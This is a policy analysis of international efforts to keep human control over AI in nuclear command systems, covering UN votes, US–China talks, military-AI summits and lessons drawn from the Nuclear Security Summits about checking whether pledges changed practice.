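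The committee approved that successor by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The United States switched to voting against it, alongside Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The American delegation argued that it could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. Balanced wording might therefore win over France and Britain, which did not vote against the broader text, but it would probably not satisfy the United States, which objects to UN rules on AI more generally.

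General Assembly resolution 80/58 led to the first UN meeting devoted to military AI and international security. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that governments and non-governmental organisations held an "informal exchange" in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. The UN's disarmament office was to summarise the discussion for the Assembly's autumn session.

AI in nuclear command was due back on the agenda at that same session, under paragraph 4 of resolution 80/23. It is not yet clear whether the First Committee voted on a new text or what action the Assembly took. That autumn, 163 states supported a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, a related issue, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Sponsors can therefore still win large majorities on military AI, but that vote does not show whether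 any nuclear-armed state has changed its position.

Frequent votes also have drawbacks. In its *Explanation of vote after the vote* (2025), the United States asked sponsors to submit their nuclear resolutions every two or three years to avoid "the same contentious votes every year". A second vote on AI in nuclear command is worth holding if the text has changed or some governments have reconsidered. Otherwise, the sponsors would do better to spend the year negotiating.

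### The 2026 review conference of the NPT

The NPT's review conference should have been a better place for this discussion than the Assembly. Its parties include the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) and nearly all the states without nuclear weapons. They normally adopt conclusions by consensus, and any wording on human control adopted this way would have had the consent of all five nuclear-weapon states. Discussing human control there also fits paragraph 3 of resolution 80/23, in which the Assembly wanted treaty meetings to develop common understandings.

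The 2026 NPT conference "failed to address the nexus between AI and nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). That assessment does not establish whether the parties agreed on a final document, which they had failed to do at the previous two conferences, in 2015 and 2022. The outcome was probably poor, since the association's journal published the assessment alongside an article on re-energising the NPT entitled "Out of the Ashes". With or without a final document, the conference produced no agreed language on AI to which governments could hold the five nuclear-weapon states.

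Six months before the conference failed, France, Britain and the United States said in a statement to the First Committee that they wanted it to succeed, and repeated their commitment to human control. The failure shows the risk of leaving the subject to consensus forums, where even a principle that several nuclear powers already profess can go unrecorded when older disputes take up the conference's time.

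### The first review conference of the ban treaty

The ban treaty, in force since January 2021, prohibits its parties from having nuclear weapons. Its first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. The 75 states that have ratified the treaty called on all nuclear-armed countries to ensure human control of their weapons, and warned against building AI and other new technologies into command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report published by 95.5 WSB.

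Another 26 states that have signed but not ratified the treaty attended, along with 46 observers, bringing the total to 147 of the UN's 193 members. Xolisa Mabhongo, the South African ambassador who presided, took this as a sign of growing interest in the nuclear threat. Attendance is weak evidence of agreement, though, because observers take on no obligations and need not support the declaration.

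The call for human control requires nothing of the 75 parties, since none may own a nuclear weapon. It is addressed entirely to governments that did not attend. It has less weight than resolution 80/23, which passed with more votes in a forum where the nuclear-armed states had to vote and could be asked for their reasons. The parties could act more directly on other subjects. They agreed on a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, although they postponed creating a trust fund.

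Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had influenced even the nuclear powers that did not attend. She noted that Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before, and that France had widened its compensation for test victims that week. The timing is suggestive, but campaigners in both countries have pressed for such measures for decades, and helping victims is a much smaller concession for a government than opening its command system to outside demands.

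### What a majority text can achieve

Mennesson and Harjani believe that resolution 80/23 helps build a norm, a shared expectation about how responsible states behave. Its supporters have put a secretive subject on the Assembly's agenda and given later negotiators human control and oversight as a reference point. A government that let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons would defy a standard that 118 states had endorsed. Over time, officials in nuclear-armed states could also cite that standard when they argue against a risky system.

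Mennesson and Harjani also read the opposition of four of the five NPT nuclear-weapon states as a sign that those governments take even non-binding texts seriously. This part of their argument is weaker because votes against are routine in the First Committee. The committee adopted 63 drafts in 2025, only 14 of them without a vote, according to a United Nations press release. A delegation may oppose a text simply because its government opposes most texts of that kind.

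Sceptics can point out that states with nuclear weapons are free to ignore the General Assembly's resolution. The American delegation said in October 2025 that the obstacle to nuclear disarmament was "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements", but the failure of Russia and China to engage in serious arms control. The statement was not about AI, but the complaint applies here too. A General Assembly vote does not give anyone the power to inspect a missile warning centre. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an Indian assessment, describes the resolution as a cautious step, limited by rivalry and by the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

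International law gives the sceptics some support. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice accepted that Assembly resolutions can be evidence of an emerging legal rule, but found that the resolutions condemning nuclear weapons had not established one because many states had voted against them or abstained. Resolution 80/23 has the same weakness, because 53 states opposed it or abstained, including every state whose conduct it is meant to govern. France, Britain and the United States also deny that the ban treaty contributes to customary international law, and would presumably say the same of the appeal for human control that its parties have now issued.

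So far, the evidence supports the sceptics on military practice. Nothing suggests that any nuclear-armed state has changed a system because of the resolution. The promises of human control that France and Britain repeat predate it, as does the joint affirmation by China and the United States in November 2024. But a resolution adopted by majority can be worthwhile without changing a weapon system within a year. The vote made most of the nuclear powers explain their positions, which differ in ways a negotiator can use. Three governments want AI's benefits acknowledged, Pakistan wants a broader account of the risks, and Russia wants the nuclear-weapon states to talk first.

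The 29 NATO governments that abstained may be a sponsor's most promising audience. All of them belong to the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group, where they can question American and British officials in private about AI in warning systems. Mexico has no such access. Belgium and Canada have already gone a little further than the others by voting in the committee to put the subject on the 2026 agenda. A sponsor could revise the text to acknowledge AI's possible benefits and describe one or two practices that human control rules out, such as software that hides raw sensor data from officers. These governments would then have something specific to ask about. Their support would also make it harder for Washington and London to dismiss the resolution as a demand from states outside their alliance.

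## Talks among nuclear-armed states and summits on military AI

None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. But several have accepted part of the same principle in smaller meetings, where they had more influence over the wording. A meeting between two presidents produced the best-known example.

### The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024

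Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Each government published the commitment in its own account of the meeting, so neither can easily deny having made it, but they did not sign a joint text.

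The United States had already promised, in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, to keep a human "in the loop". China had made no comparable public promise. In May 2024 an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match the American, British and French commitments. That same month, American and Chinese officials had held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva, without reaching an agreement.

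The Lima wording covers only the decision itself. The formula of Britain, France and the United States also requires human control and involvement in the actions that inform and execute it. The table applies both to some hypothetical uses of AI:

| Stage | Hypothetical use of AI | Lima wording | Formula of the three Western powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Sorting sensor data and reporting an attack | Not covered | A person must stay involved |
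| Advice | Ranking the possible responses | Not clearly covered | A person must stay involved |
| Decision | Ordering the use of a weapon | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Execution | Choosing which crews receive the order | Not clearly covered | A person must stay involved |

A president who simply approved the software's first choice would satisfy the Lima wording, and even the broader formula does not define "involvement".

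Three months after Biden and Xi met in Lima, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, published *The AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025). In it, CNAS urges American policymakers to develop policy and technical criteria for exactly how and when to keep people in the loop on all nuclear-related processes. CNAS lists three factors that determine whether a new use of AI makes nuclear war more likely: the role of humans, whether the AI becomes a single point of failure, and its effect on the balance between attack and defence. Biden and Xi addressed only the role of humans, and only in the decision to use nuclear weapons.

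Still, they may have been able to agree only because the commitment was so brief. China publishes little about its nuclear forces, and any text on warning systems would have invited questions about those forces. If later talks take place, negotiators can also build on this short principle.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

Little seems to have come of the Lima commitment for almost two years. On 20 September 2026, after talks with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the Treasury Secretary wanted the two leading AI powers to become more transparent. Chinese state media said only that the two men had discussed AI-related issues.

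Trump and Xi approved the idea at their summit in Washington that week. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two sides also agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

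The Chinese account had a different emphasis. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two leaders had agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China also announced the two governments would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The memorandum may matter more than the AI channel for nuclear weapons, because military officers would have to explain a strange radar reading, while the Treasury led the talks on AI incidents.

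The AI channel would be most useful when one side cannot tell an accident from an attack. If an AI program developed by an American company got out of control and entered a Chinese military network, a prompt call from Washington could keep Beijing from treating the intrusion as preparation for war. A fault in a missile-warning system is a harder case because reporting it reveals a weakness. The United States would be unlikely to tell China that American software had misread a satellite image unless Chinese forces had already reacted.

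A channel is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts see room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management but expect mistrust to get in the way. The two governments could reduce that danger by agreeing on a short list of incidents that require a call and testing the line every month.

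The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told an American television channel that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first referred to "any military decisions", but then said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". These commitments differ greatly, because many air-defence systems can already fire at incoming missiles without human approval. Reuters does not quote him mentioning nuclear weapons, although any nuclear strike would surely count as a major action.

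Nine days after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries is to be drawn up. An agreed text on human control would fit naturally in that plan. It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November as intended.

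### Russia, Britain and France

Britain and France made the same promise as the United States in a joint paper by the three governments for the 2022 NPT review conference. Britain also promised in its 2022 defence AI strategy to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI it uses in its strategic systems.

Russia has not joined them. Its nuclear doctrine of November 2024 leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, which implies human control but does not address AI in warning or planning. Foreign analysts also worry about Perimeter, a Soviet-era system for passing on launch orders if an attack kills the country's leaders. By most accounts, a duty crew must still act before it can send the orders. Russia could do much to reassure other governments by confirming this publicly, though it may think that uncertainty about Perimeter helps deter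 an attack.

The five recognised nuclear powers do not seem to have discussed AI in their official talks on reducing nuclear risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) says the talks did not cover AI and nuclear weapons. The five leaders' joint statement of January 2022, which declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, did not mention AI either. In 2025, Russia argued that the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject before the General Assembly did, although they had apparently not yet begun to do so.

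A smaller group of nuclear-armed states might begin talks on military AI. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in China in November 2026 and announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). It is unclear whether the agreements on nuclear risks cover AI. If they do, Britain and France will have had no part in drafting them.

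### The dialogue among experts from the five powers

Unofficial contacts went further. From January 2022 to December 2024, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, brought together experts from China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, helped fund the talks. They included four in-person roundtables, as well as online conferences and consultations with the five countries' disarmament ambassadors. Politicians, military officials, AI specialists and academics attended the last roundtable in Geneva.

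The dialogue began with catastrophic risks in general and gradually narrowed to AI in nuclear command. The Future of Life Institute and the Strategic Foresight Group then published a proposed framework, which does not bind the participants or their governments. It has five parts:

1. **Principles.** People should keep control of every nuclear decision, including the assessment of what AI systems tell them. If AI detects a threat, commanders should have a separate source to compare it with. No electronic link should connect the launch command to warning or advisory systems.
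2. **A ban on AI attacks.** The five would promise not to use AI to disrupt one another's command systems, for example through cyberattacks or corrupted training data. They would also avoid systems that could start a pre-emptive strike on the basis of a prediction.
3. **National measures.** Each country would audit its own AI, practise crises in war games and develop backup algorithms trained on different data.
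4. **Joint work.** The five would add AI terms to their existing nuclear glossary, publish their nuclear doctrines, set test standards and create a way to contact one another quickly if an AI system fails. Senior military leaders would meet every two years. An intergovernmental agency might follow.
5. **A declaration by the five leaders.** It would commit them to human responsibility for nuclear decisions, and the UN Security Council could endorse it.

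The two organisations list ten obstacles to an agreement. Several stem from secrecy, because governments classify their algorithms and command systems. Others stem from rivalry, since the five countries distrust one another and each fears losing an advantage. The countries also differ on law and ethics, and much of the technology has civilian uses. A government that wants to invest heavily in AI may deny the risks to calm its public.

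A less obvious obstacle is that none of the five is sure how it might use AI in its own nuclear command. An undecided government will hesitate to give up an option, even one it may never want. This is a reason to hold talks early, before each country has bought systems that its armed forces will want to keep.

Verification is probably the most difficult problem, because inspectors cannot see an algorithm the way they can count missiles in their silos. The two organisations accept this and say full transparency is only possible in the distant future. For now, they want systems that can explain their output to the officers who use them, which requires no disclosure to a rival.

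The proposed ban on attacks would be even harder to verify. An intruder in a command network may be spying or preparing to disable it, and the victim often cannot tell which. CNAS instead recommends better cyber and space defences, so that attacking these systems brings less advantage. Governments can build defences without trusting anyone, but they would still benefit from a promise not to attack, especially if violations were likely to be discovered.

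The framework also includes steps that would reveal almost nothing, such as adding "human control" and "decision support" to the glossary. To add them, officials from all five countries would have to compare what they mean by those terms. This comparison would not limit any weapon, but negotiators need it to write a useful declaration.

A pledge that people will decide on nuclear use may not offer China what it wants, because it does not make China's mobile missile launchers any safer. China relies on these launchers, which survive because an enemy doesn't know where they all are. The Future of Life Institute and its partner warn that AI could help find them by analysing intelligence data.

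The dialogue's influence on governments is hard to establish. Its last roundtable ran from 4 to 6 December 2024, almost three weeks after the Lima meeting, so the final proposals cannot have shaped what Biden and Xi agreed. The incident channel of 2026 resembles the proposed crisis mechanism, but officials could easily have taken the idea from Cold War hotlines.

### The summits on responsible military AI

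In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Governments, companies and researchers attend, and governments can endorse a non-binding text at the end of each summit.

| Summit | Outcome text | Nuclear passage | Endorsements | Notable absentees from the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | None | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia, which was not invited, and Israel |
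| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Human control and involvement in nuclear decisions | About 60 states, including the United States, Britain and France | China and Russia |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | A set of 20 principles | None reported | 35 of the 85 states present, including Britain and France | United States, China and Russia |

In The Hague, governments endorsed general points about using AI responsibly and complying with international law. China could support the text because it required almost nothing specific. In Seoul, the drafters added a nuclear passage that repeated, nearly word for word, a formula Britain, France and the United States had already accepted. The passage therefore committed those three countries to nothing new, but some 57 other governments also endorsed the formula.

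China sent a delegation to Seoul but did not endorse the Blueprint. Two months later in Lima, Xi accepted the narrower wording that people should decide on nuclear use. In Seoul, China may have objected to the broader formula, to another part of the Blueprint, or to joining a text largely shaped by American allies. A negotiator who wants China to accept more than it did in Lima would need to find out the reason.

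The principles set out at the A Coruña summit included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight where security permits. Neither of the two leading military AI powers endorsed the text, and it had little more than half the support of the previous summit's text. Some governments were reportedly uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies, and some delegates blamed strained relations between Washington and its European allies.

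The summits do not need consensus, but their passage on nuclear weapons has been much less durable than a treaty rule. It appeared at one of three summits, and no government has to explain why it endorsed the Seoul text but not the next one.

### The American political declaration

The United States presented its own text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, in The Hague in February 2023. The first version included the sentence on human control of nuclear decisions, but the version the United States relaunched with other governments that November omitted it.

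Removing the sentence on nuclear use probably made the declaration easier to endorse. Governments without nuclear weapons may not want to sign a text that treats nuclear use as a normal decision for a state, and nuclear-armed governments may object to a wider group discussing their command systems. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China, Russia and India had not.

The endorsing states promise, among other things, to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses of AI, to test systems within clearly defined uses, and to keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These measures would be sensible for a missile-warning centre, though the final text does not mention one. The declaration does not provide for inspections, and each government judges its own compliance.

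The declaration's current status is uncertain. The United States does not appear to have withdrawn it, and the other governments can keep applying its measures at home. But the United States did not endorse the A Coruña principles, and in 2025 it voted against the General Assembly's text on military AI. Although it founded the declaration, it no longer actively promotes it, and it is hard to see who else would recruit new states.

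### UNIDIR's Centre of Excellence

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva is trying a forum that does not depend on states signing an agreement. In 2025 it held a two-day conference with Microsoft on AI, security and ethics, as part of a standing roundtable of governments, industry and researchers. The conference had nearly 500 participants and more than 50 expert speakers. UNIDIR lists cybersecurity, international law, human rights and disarmament among the themes.

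In summer 2026 UNIDIR established a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which UNIDIR (2026) describes as a "global, permanent platform" for AI governance in that field. Its director, Robin Geiss, said in October that all five recognised nuclear powers had helped fund it, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). This is unusual, since these governments cannot agree on a General Assembly resolution. But funding research is a small commitment and does not oblige a government to accept the findings. Having several rival donors may make it easier for UNIDIR to convince each of them that the centre is not working for another.

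Geiss announced that a new forum would open on 22 October, with participants from "every relevant sector and all over the world", but was vague about what it would do. The REAIM summits and UNIDIR's own roundtable had already brought similar groups together, so the news report's description of the new forum as the first international one for the main participants in the debate is doubtful. The new forum does have the advantage of belonging to a permanent centre, while each REAIM summit needs a host.

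The centre has two other projects. One is a set of voluntary guidelines for companies that design military AI, and UNIDIR planned to consult software developers, subcontractors and investors that week. Such guidelines could affect nuclear command even if governments refuse to discuss it, because a supplier may be able to decide whether officers can see the raw data behind an alert. The other project concerns armed groups that use AI for planning and logistics. Such a group might plan a theft or sabotage, which falls under nuclear security in the IAEA's sense, so regulators would have good reason to follow the project.

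The launch does not appear to have produced an agreed text or a new commitment by any government. On 18 November, UNIDIR announced an event to review the centre's first six months, covering its progress, activities and opportunities to take part. *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI in Security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), published three days before the launch, is the most tangible recent output. It sets out technical, legal and political points for governments to consider when they write a national strategy on military AI. UNIDIR had circulated a draft by 2025, so the guidelines came from work that predates the new forum.

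A nuclear-armed government could use the guidelines to decide what it wants from AI before it negotiates, which would remove one of the obstacles identified in the five-country dialogue. But the governments most likely to adopt the guidelines are probably ones that have no strategy yet, and few of these have nuclear weapons.

### Which talks changed a stated policy

The case that talks made a difference is strongest for the Lima meeting. American officials had been asking China for a public commitment to human control of nuclear use, and before Lima China had not made one at that level. This sequence is good evidence that the talks mattered, although China probably gave up little by making the commitment. It has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, so it has less reason than some other states to build a system that could launch within minutes of a warning.

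The Shenzhen understanding could be a larger change, because it would extend human involvement to conventional operations and come from an American administration that rejects UN rules on military AI. The evidence so far is a cabinet member's description on television, given in two versions. A text published by both governments would show whether and how far the policy had changed.

The REAIM summits did not change the nuclear policy of any of the five powers. They spread the Western formula to dozens of other governments, which may help in later negotiations, but China declined it and Russia did not attend. The United States did become less willing to join such texts, but because of a new administration rather than the summits. The political declaration, the five-country dialogue and UNIDIR's centre have had no known effect on what any nuclear power says about its weapons.

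Talks between the two governments have therefore achieved more than the larger meetings, but their results are easier to lose. Biden and Xi agreed on a single sentence, with no definitions and no date for further talks, and Biden left office two months later. The officials who prepare the AI dialogue could protect the Lima sentence by copying it into the planned action plan. They could then ask each side whether "the decision" begins when the president is told of an attack or when software first reports one.

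## Checking whether a forum has changed practice

An agreed text on AI does not prove that any guard, inspector or officer works differently because of it. Anyone judging a forum can look for five stages: participants agreed on a text, states adopted it at home, operators applied it, someone checked, and the risk fell. The talks on AI are too recent to have completed all five. The Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016, which dealt mainly with the theft of nuclear material, have a record long enough to judge.

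### Evidence for each stage

| Stage | Evidence that shows it | Evidence often mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants agreed on a text | The published wording and a list of who accepted it | Attendance figures, speeches, a chair's summary |
| States adopted it at home | A law, regulation or licence condition that contains the rule | A pledge to adopt it |
| Operators applied it | Site records, staffing and test results | The regulation itself, or the number of people trained |
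| Someone checked | Findings by a reviewer who had access and was free to report failure | A government's report on itself |
| Risk fell | Material gone from a site, or better results in realistic tests against current threats | Money spent, or a year without a known theft |

Training figures can easily be mistaken for evidence of changed practice. The IAEA ran 157 courses, workshops and schools on nuclear security in 2024, and participants gave them an average rating of 4.74 out of 5. The rating shows that they liked the courses. The agency also surveyed about 2,800 participants six months after their training to find out whether they could use it at work. Their answers are better evidence of changed practice, but they are self-reported.

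Proof that practice changed does not show that the forum caused the change. An operator may have ordered new cameras before the meeting began, so an evaluator also has to consider what would have happened without the forum.

### Pledges at the Nuclear Security Summits

In April 2009, Barack Obama announced an international effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years, and proposed a summit on the subject. Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. Forty-seven countries attended the first summit, and 53 attended each of the next two.

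Each summit's communiqué required consensus, but governments could also make their own pledges. A national pledge, or "house gift", was one government's promise of a specific action, such as ratifying a treaty or giving up its highly enriched uranium, which terrorists could use in a bomb. A joint pledge, or "gift basket", was a statement on a subject such as insider threats or transport, signed by several governments without needing anyone else's agreement. Cann, Davenport and Parker report in *The Nuclear Security Summit* (2016) that these groups ranged from three to 35 countries. The pledges had no legal force, but leaders knew they would face the same colleagues two years later.

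Tobey (2016), in *Descending From the Summit*, explains why the method suited nuclear security. A government that guards its plutonium better is safer even if its neighbours do nothing, whereas one that cuts carbon emissions when others don't may lose business. The same reasoning applies to a power plant that tests its AI cameras, but less well to nuclear command, where a government may fear that a rival with fewer human checks will react faster.

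Sources differ on how many pledges governments made and what share they fulfilled. Cann and colleagues counted 60 national pledges in 2010 and found that more than 90% had been fulfilled by the Seoul summit. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* lists 67, about 80% of them completed, although the association also co-published Cann and colleagues' report. The White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) claims that governments made more than 260 national pledges at the first three summits and implemented over three quarters of them. Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly (2018), in *The Nuclear Security Summits*, count more than 935 commitments across all four summits, presumably because they divided governments' statements more finely.

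All these success rates probably make the summits look more effective than they were. Governments chose their own pledges, and in 2010 they could include actions they had recently completed. They also rejected a common reporting template before the Seoul summit. More than 90% of participants submitted voluntary progress reports in 2012 and 2014, but the reports varied in quality and nobody was responsible for checking them.

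### Which results would have come anyway

Cann and colleagues report that more than 1.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium had been recovered or eliminated by January 2016. Tobey, writing after the last summit, gives a figure of more than three tonnes. Even the larger figure is less than 0.2% of the world's roughly 1,900 tonnes, most of which is in military programmes that the summits hardly addressed.

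The number of countries with such material is a better measure, because a thief needs only one badly guarded building. That number fell from 32 in 2010 to 24 by the end of 2015. Kutchesfahani and colleagues give 22 for 2018, "down from more than 50", but that peak came before the summits. A reader who counted from it would credit the summits with nearly three times the actual decline.

Many of these removals would probably have happened without the summits, only later. Tobey reports that by the end of 2008, 52 research reactors had already switched from highly enriched uranium to a safer fuel, and American programmes had helped move nearly two tonnes of bomb material to secure storage. He was a senior official in the US agency that ran much of this work, so he has a reason to stress it, but data from Cann and colleagues also support this view. Of ten countries that gave up their last highly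 enriched uranium between 2010 and 2015, four (Austria, Jamaica, Serbia and Uzbekistan) did not take part in the summits.

Speeding up projects was still useful. Tobey writes that many were stuck awaiting final approval, and that the summits gave officials a deadline. Ukraine promised in 2010 to remove its highly enriched uranium, enough for four bombs, and finished in 2012. Russia seized Crimea two years later, so a removal planned for 2015 might never have happened.

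The summits probably also helped the Amendment to the Physical Protection Convention enter into force sooner. About three quarters of the participants that had not ratified it before the first summit did so by January 2016 (26 of 35), compared with roughly a quarter of the remaining countries outside the summits (30 countries). Participants tended to have more nuclear material and therefore more reason to join, so the summits do not account for the whole difference. If ratifications had continued at the pace of 2005 to 2010, the Amendment would have entered into force around 2019 or 2020 instead of 2016.

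A joint pledge from 2014 can more plausibly be credited to the summits. Thirty-five governments promised to meet the aims of the IAEA's security recommendations in their national rules and to accept regular reviews. The IAEA then opened the pledge to all its members. Jordan joined in 2015, and China and India joined at the 2016 summit. Laura Holgate, who had led the American preparations, writes in the report by Kutchesfahani and colleagues that little had happened since, despite diplomatic pressure. The list stopped growing once the summits ended, which suggests that the leaders' deadlines had mattered.

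### Guards, inspections and risk

There is less evidence that operators changed how they worked. Belgium took part in all four summits, ratified the Amendment and hosted an IAEA peer review. Yet according to Tobey, it moved to put armed guards at its nuclear sites only after the Paris attacks of November 2015. In July 2012, four months after the Seoul summit, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through several barriers at the main American store of highly enriched uranium.

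The best independent checks came from auditors. *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, covers 55 visits that US teams made from 1994 to 2010 to foreign sites holding US nuclear material. The teams found that countries met international security guidelines only about half the time. GAO also criticised the US programme that secured buildings in Russia and other former Soviet states for measuring success unclearly, because it counted buildings with security upgrades as completed.

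Obama's four-year goal was almost impossible to check. GAO found that the American strategy for meeting it did not identify the vulnerable foreign sites. Ford (2010), a former Bush administration official, noted in a sceptical speech, *Controlling Nuclear Materials Worldwide*, that the first summit's communiqué seemed to restart the four years. Governments declared the goal a success in 2014, but outsiders could not confirm or refute that claim without a list of sites.

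It is harder still to say whether the risk fell. In *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn, Malin and colleagues (2016) judged that security had improved modestly in the two years before the last summit, but that the Islamic State had grown so much stronger that the overall risk of nuclear terrorism might have risen. It would be unfair to blame the summits for that, since they could not control how strong attackers became. The firmest claim is that removing all nuclear material from a site eliminates the risk of theft there.

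### What lasted after 2016, and what Russia's absence cost

At the last summit, governments adopted action plans for five existing bodies, including the IAEA and INTERPOL, with 137 commitments in total. About 40 countries formed a Nuclear Security Contact Group to meet every year and follow up on earlier pledges. Many governments had promised training centres at the summits, and these have lasted well. The IAEA network that connects them grew from 29 member states in 2012 to 71 by 2024.

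The practice of making pledges lasted less well. Holgate writes that the United States tried to carry it over to the IAEA's ministerial conference of December 2016 and largely failed. She thought that by 2018 working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten what their leaders had promised. States at the 2024 ministerial conference could not agree on a declaration. Many of the experts NTI polled at the July 2025 meeting of the Global Dialogue worried that nuclear security had declined over the previous five years.

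Russia was the only country to refuse its invitation to the final summit, in 2016. It objected to how the organisers ran the process and to what it saw as interference in the IAEA's work. Its relations with Washington were already poor after its seizure of Crimea. Because Russia stayed away, the summit produced no pledges from the country with the world's largest nuclear stockpiles, held in the largest number of buildings. Russia had not joined the 2014 pledge on the IAEA's recommendations either.

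The end of most direct cooperation with the United States probably did more harm than the boycott. By the end of 2008, the two countries had upgraded security at 148 Russian sites that held nuclear weapons or material. Bunn and colleagues warned in 2016 that these measures might erode, because the joint work had largely stopped and Russia's nuclear agency faced a 10% budget cut. Russia's attendance at one more summit would have done little to reverse this.

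Russia's opposition did more damage once the work returned to bodies where Russia had a say. Holgate mentions Russian efforts to undermine anything that looked like a legacy of the summits, and lingering resentment among countries that were not invited. An article from CSIS, a Washington research institute, also concludes that disputes over invitations created new barriers to progress. A convener who invites only willing governments to a meeting on AI should therefore plan early for how the others can join, especially if the results will later need consensus at the IAEA.

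### Peer review, treaty reports and the index

Three tools already exist for checking a country's nuclear security, and a forum on AI could use them instead of inventing its own.

In a peer review by the IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service, a team of foreign experts compares a country's rules and selected sites with IAEA guidance. The team can see equipment and question staff, so this is the closest of the three to an inspection. But the team comes only when a government invites it, and its advice is not binding. By the end of 2024 the IAEA had carried out 108 of these reviews in 63 states, including six that year. At that pace, it would need more than ten years to revisit all 63. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* (2016) called for regular reviews in every state with nuclear material or facilities, and for governments to publish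 the results without the sensitive parts.

Of the 165 parties to the Physical Protection Convention, 84 had sent the IAEA their laws and regulations by the end of 2024, as the treaty requires, six of them for the first time that year. These submissions can show that a rule exists but not that anyone follows it. Kees Nederlof, a retired Dutch ambassador who contributed to the report by Kutchesfahani and colleagues, complained in 2018 that the IAEA was reluctant to reveal how many parties had complied. The agency now publishes the total, which may or may not be a result of his complaint.

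The Nuclear Threat Initiative's Nuclear Security Index scores countries mainly on published laws, regulations and commitments. The Initiative can assess a country without being invited. The 2023 edition bluntly called the countries and areas with the greatest responsibility for preventing nuclear terrorism "derelict in their duty". But the Initiative cannot inspect plants, so a country with good rules and tired guards may score well, while one that protects its sites properly but publishes little may score badly.

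None of the three appears to include a standard question about AI. A peer review team could ask about an AI camera as part of a site's physical protection or computer security, but the guidance it works from does not yet cover AI directly. Adding one question to each would be an easy start. Reviewers could ask to see the last test of any AI system that controls access, and ask who approved its latest change. States could note any national rules on AI in their treaty reports, if the 2027 conference asks them to, and the index could score whether regulators require AI systems to be retested after a change.

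### Why a promise about AI is harder to check

When a country promises to give up its uranium and ships it abroad, the receiving country can weigh it on arrival, and a visitor can see that the old store is empty. The government would have to obtain new material to break its promise. An operator that promises to stop using a face-recognition model, however, can delete it from the gate's computer and keep a copy elsewhere, and no inspector can prove that the copy does not exist.

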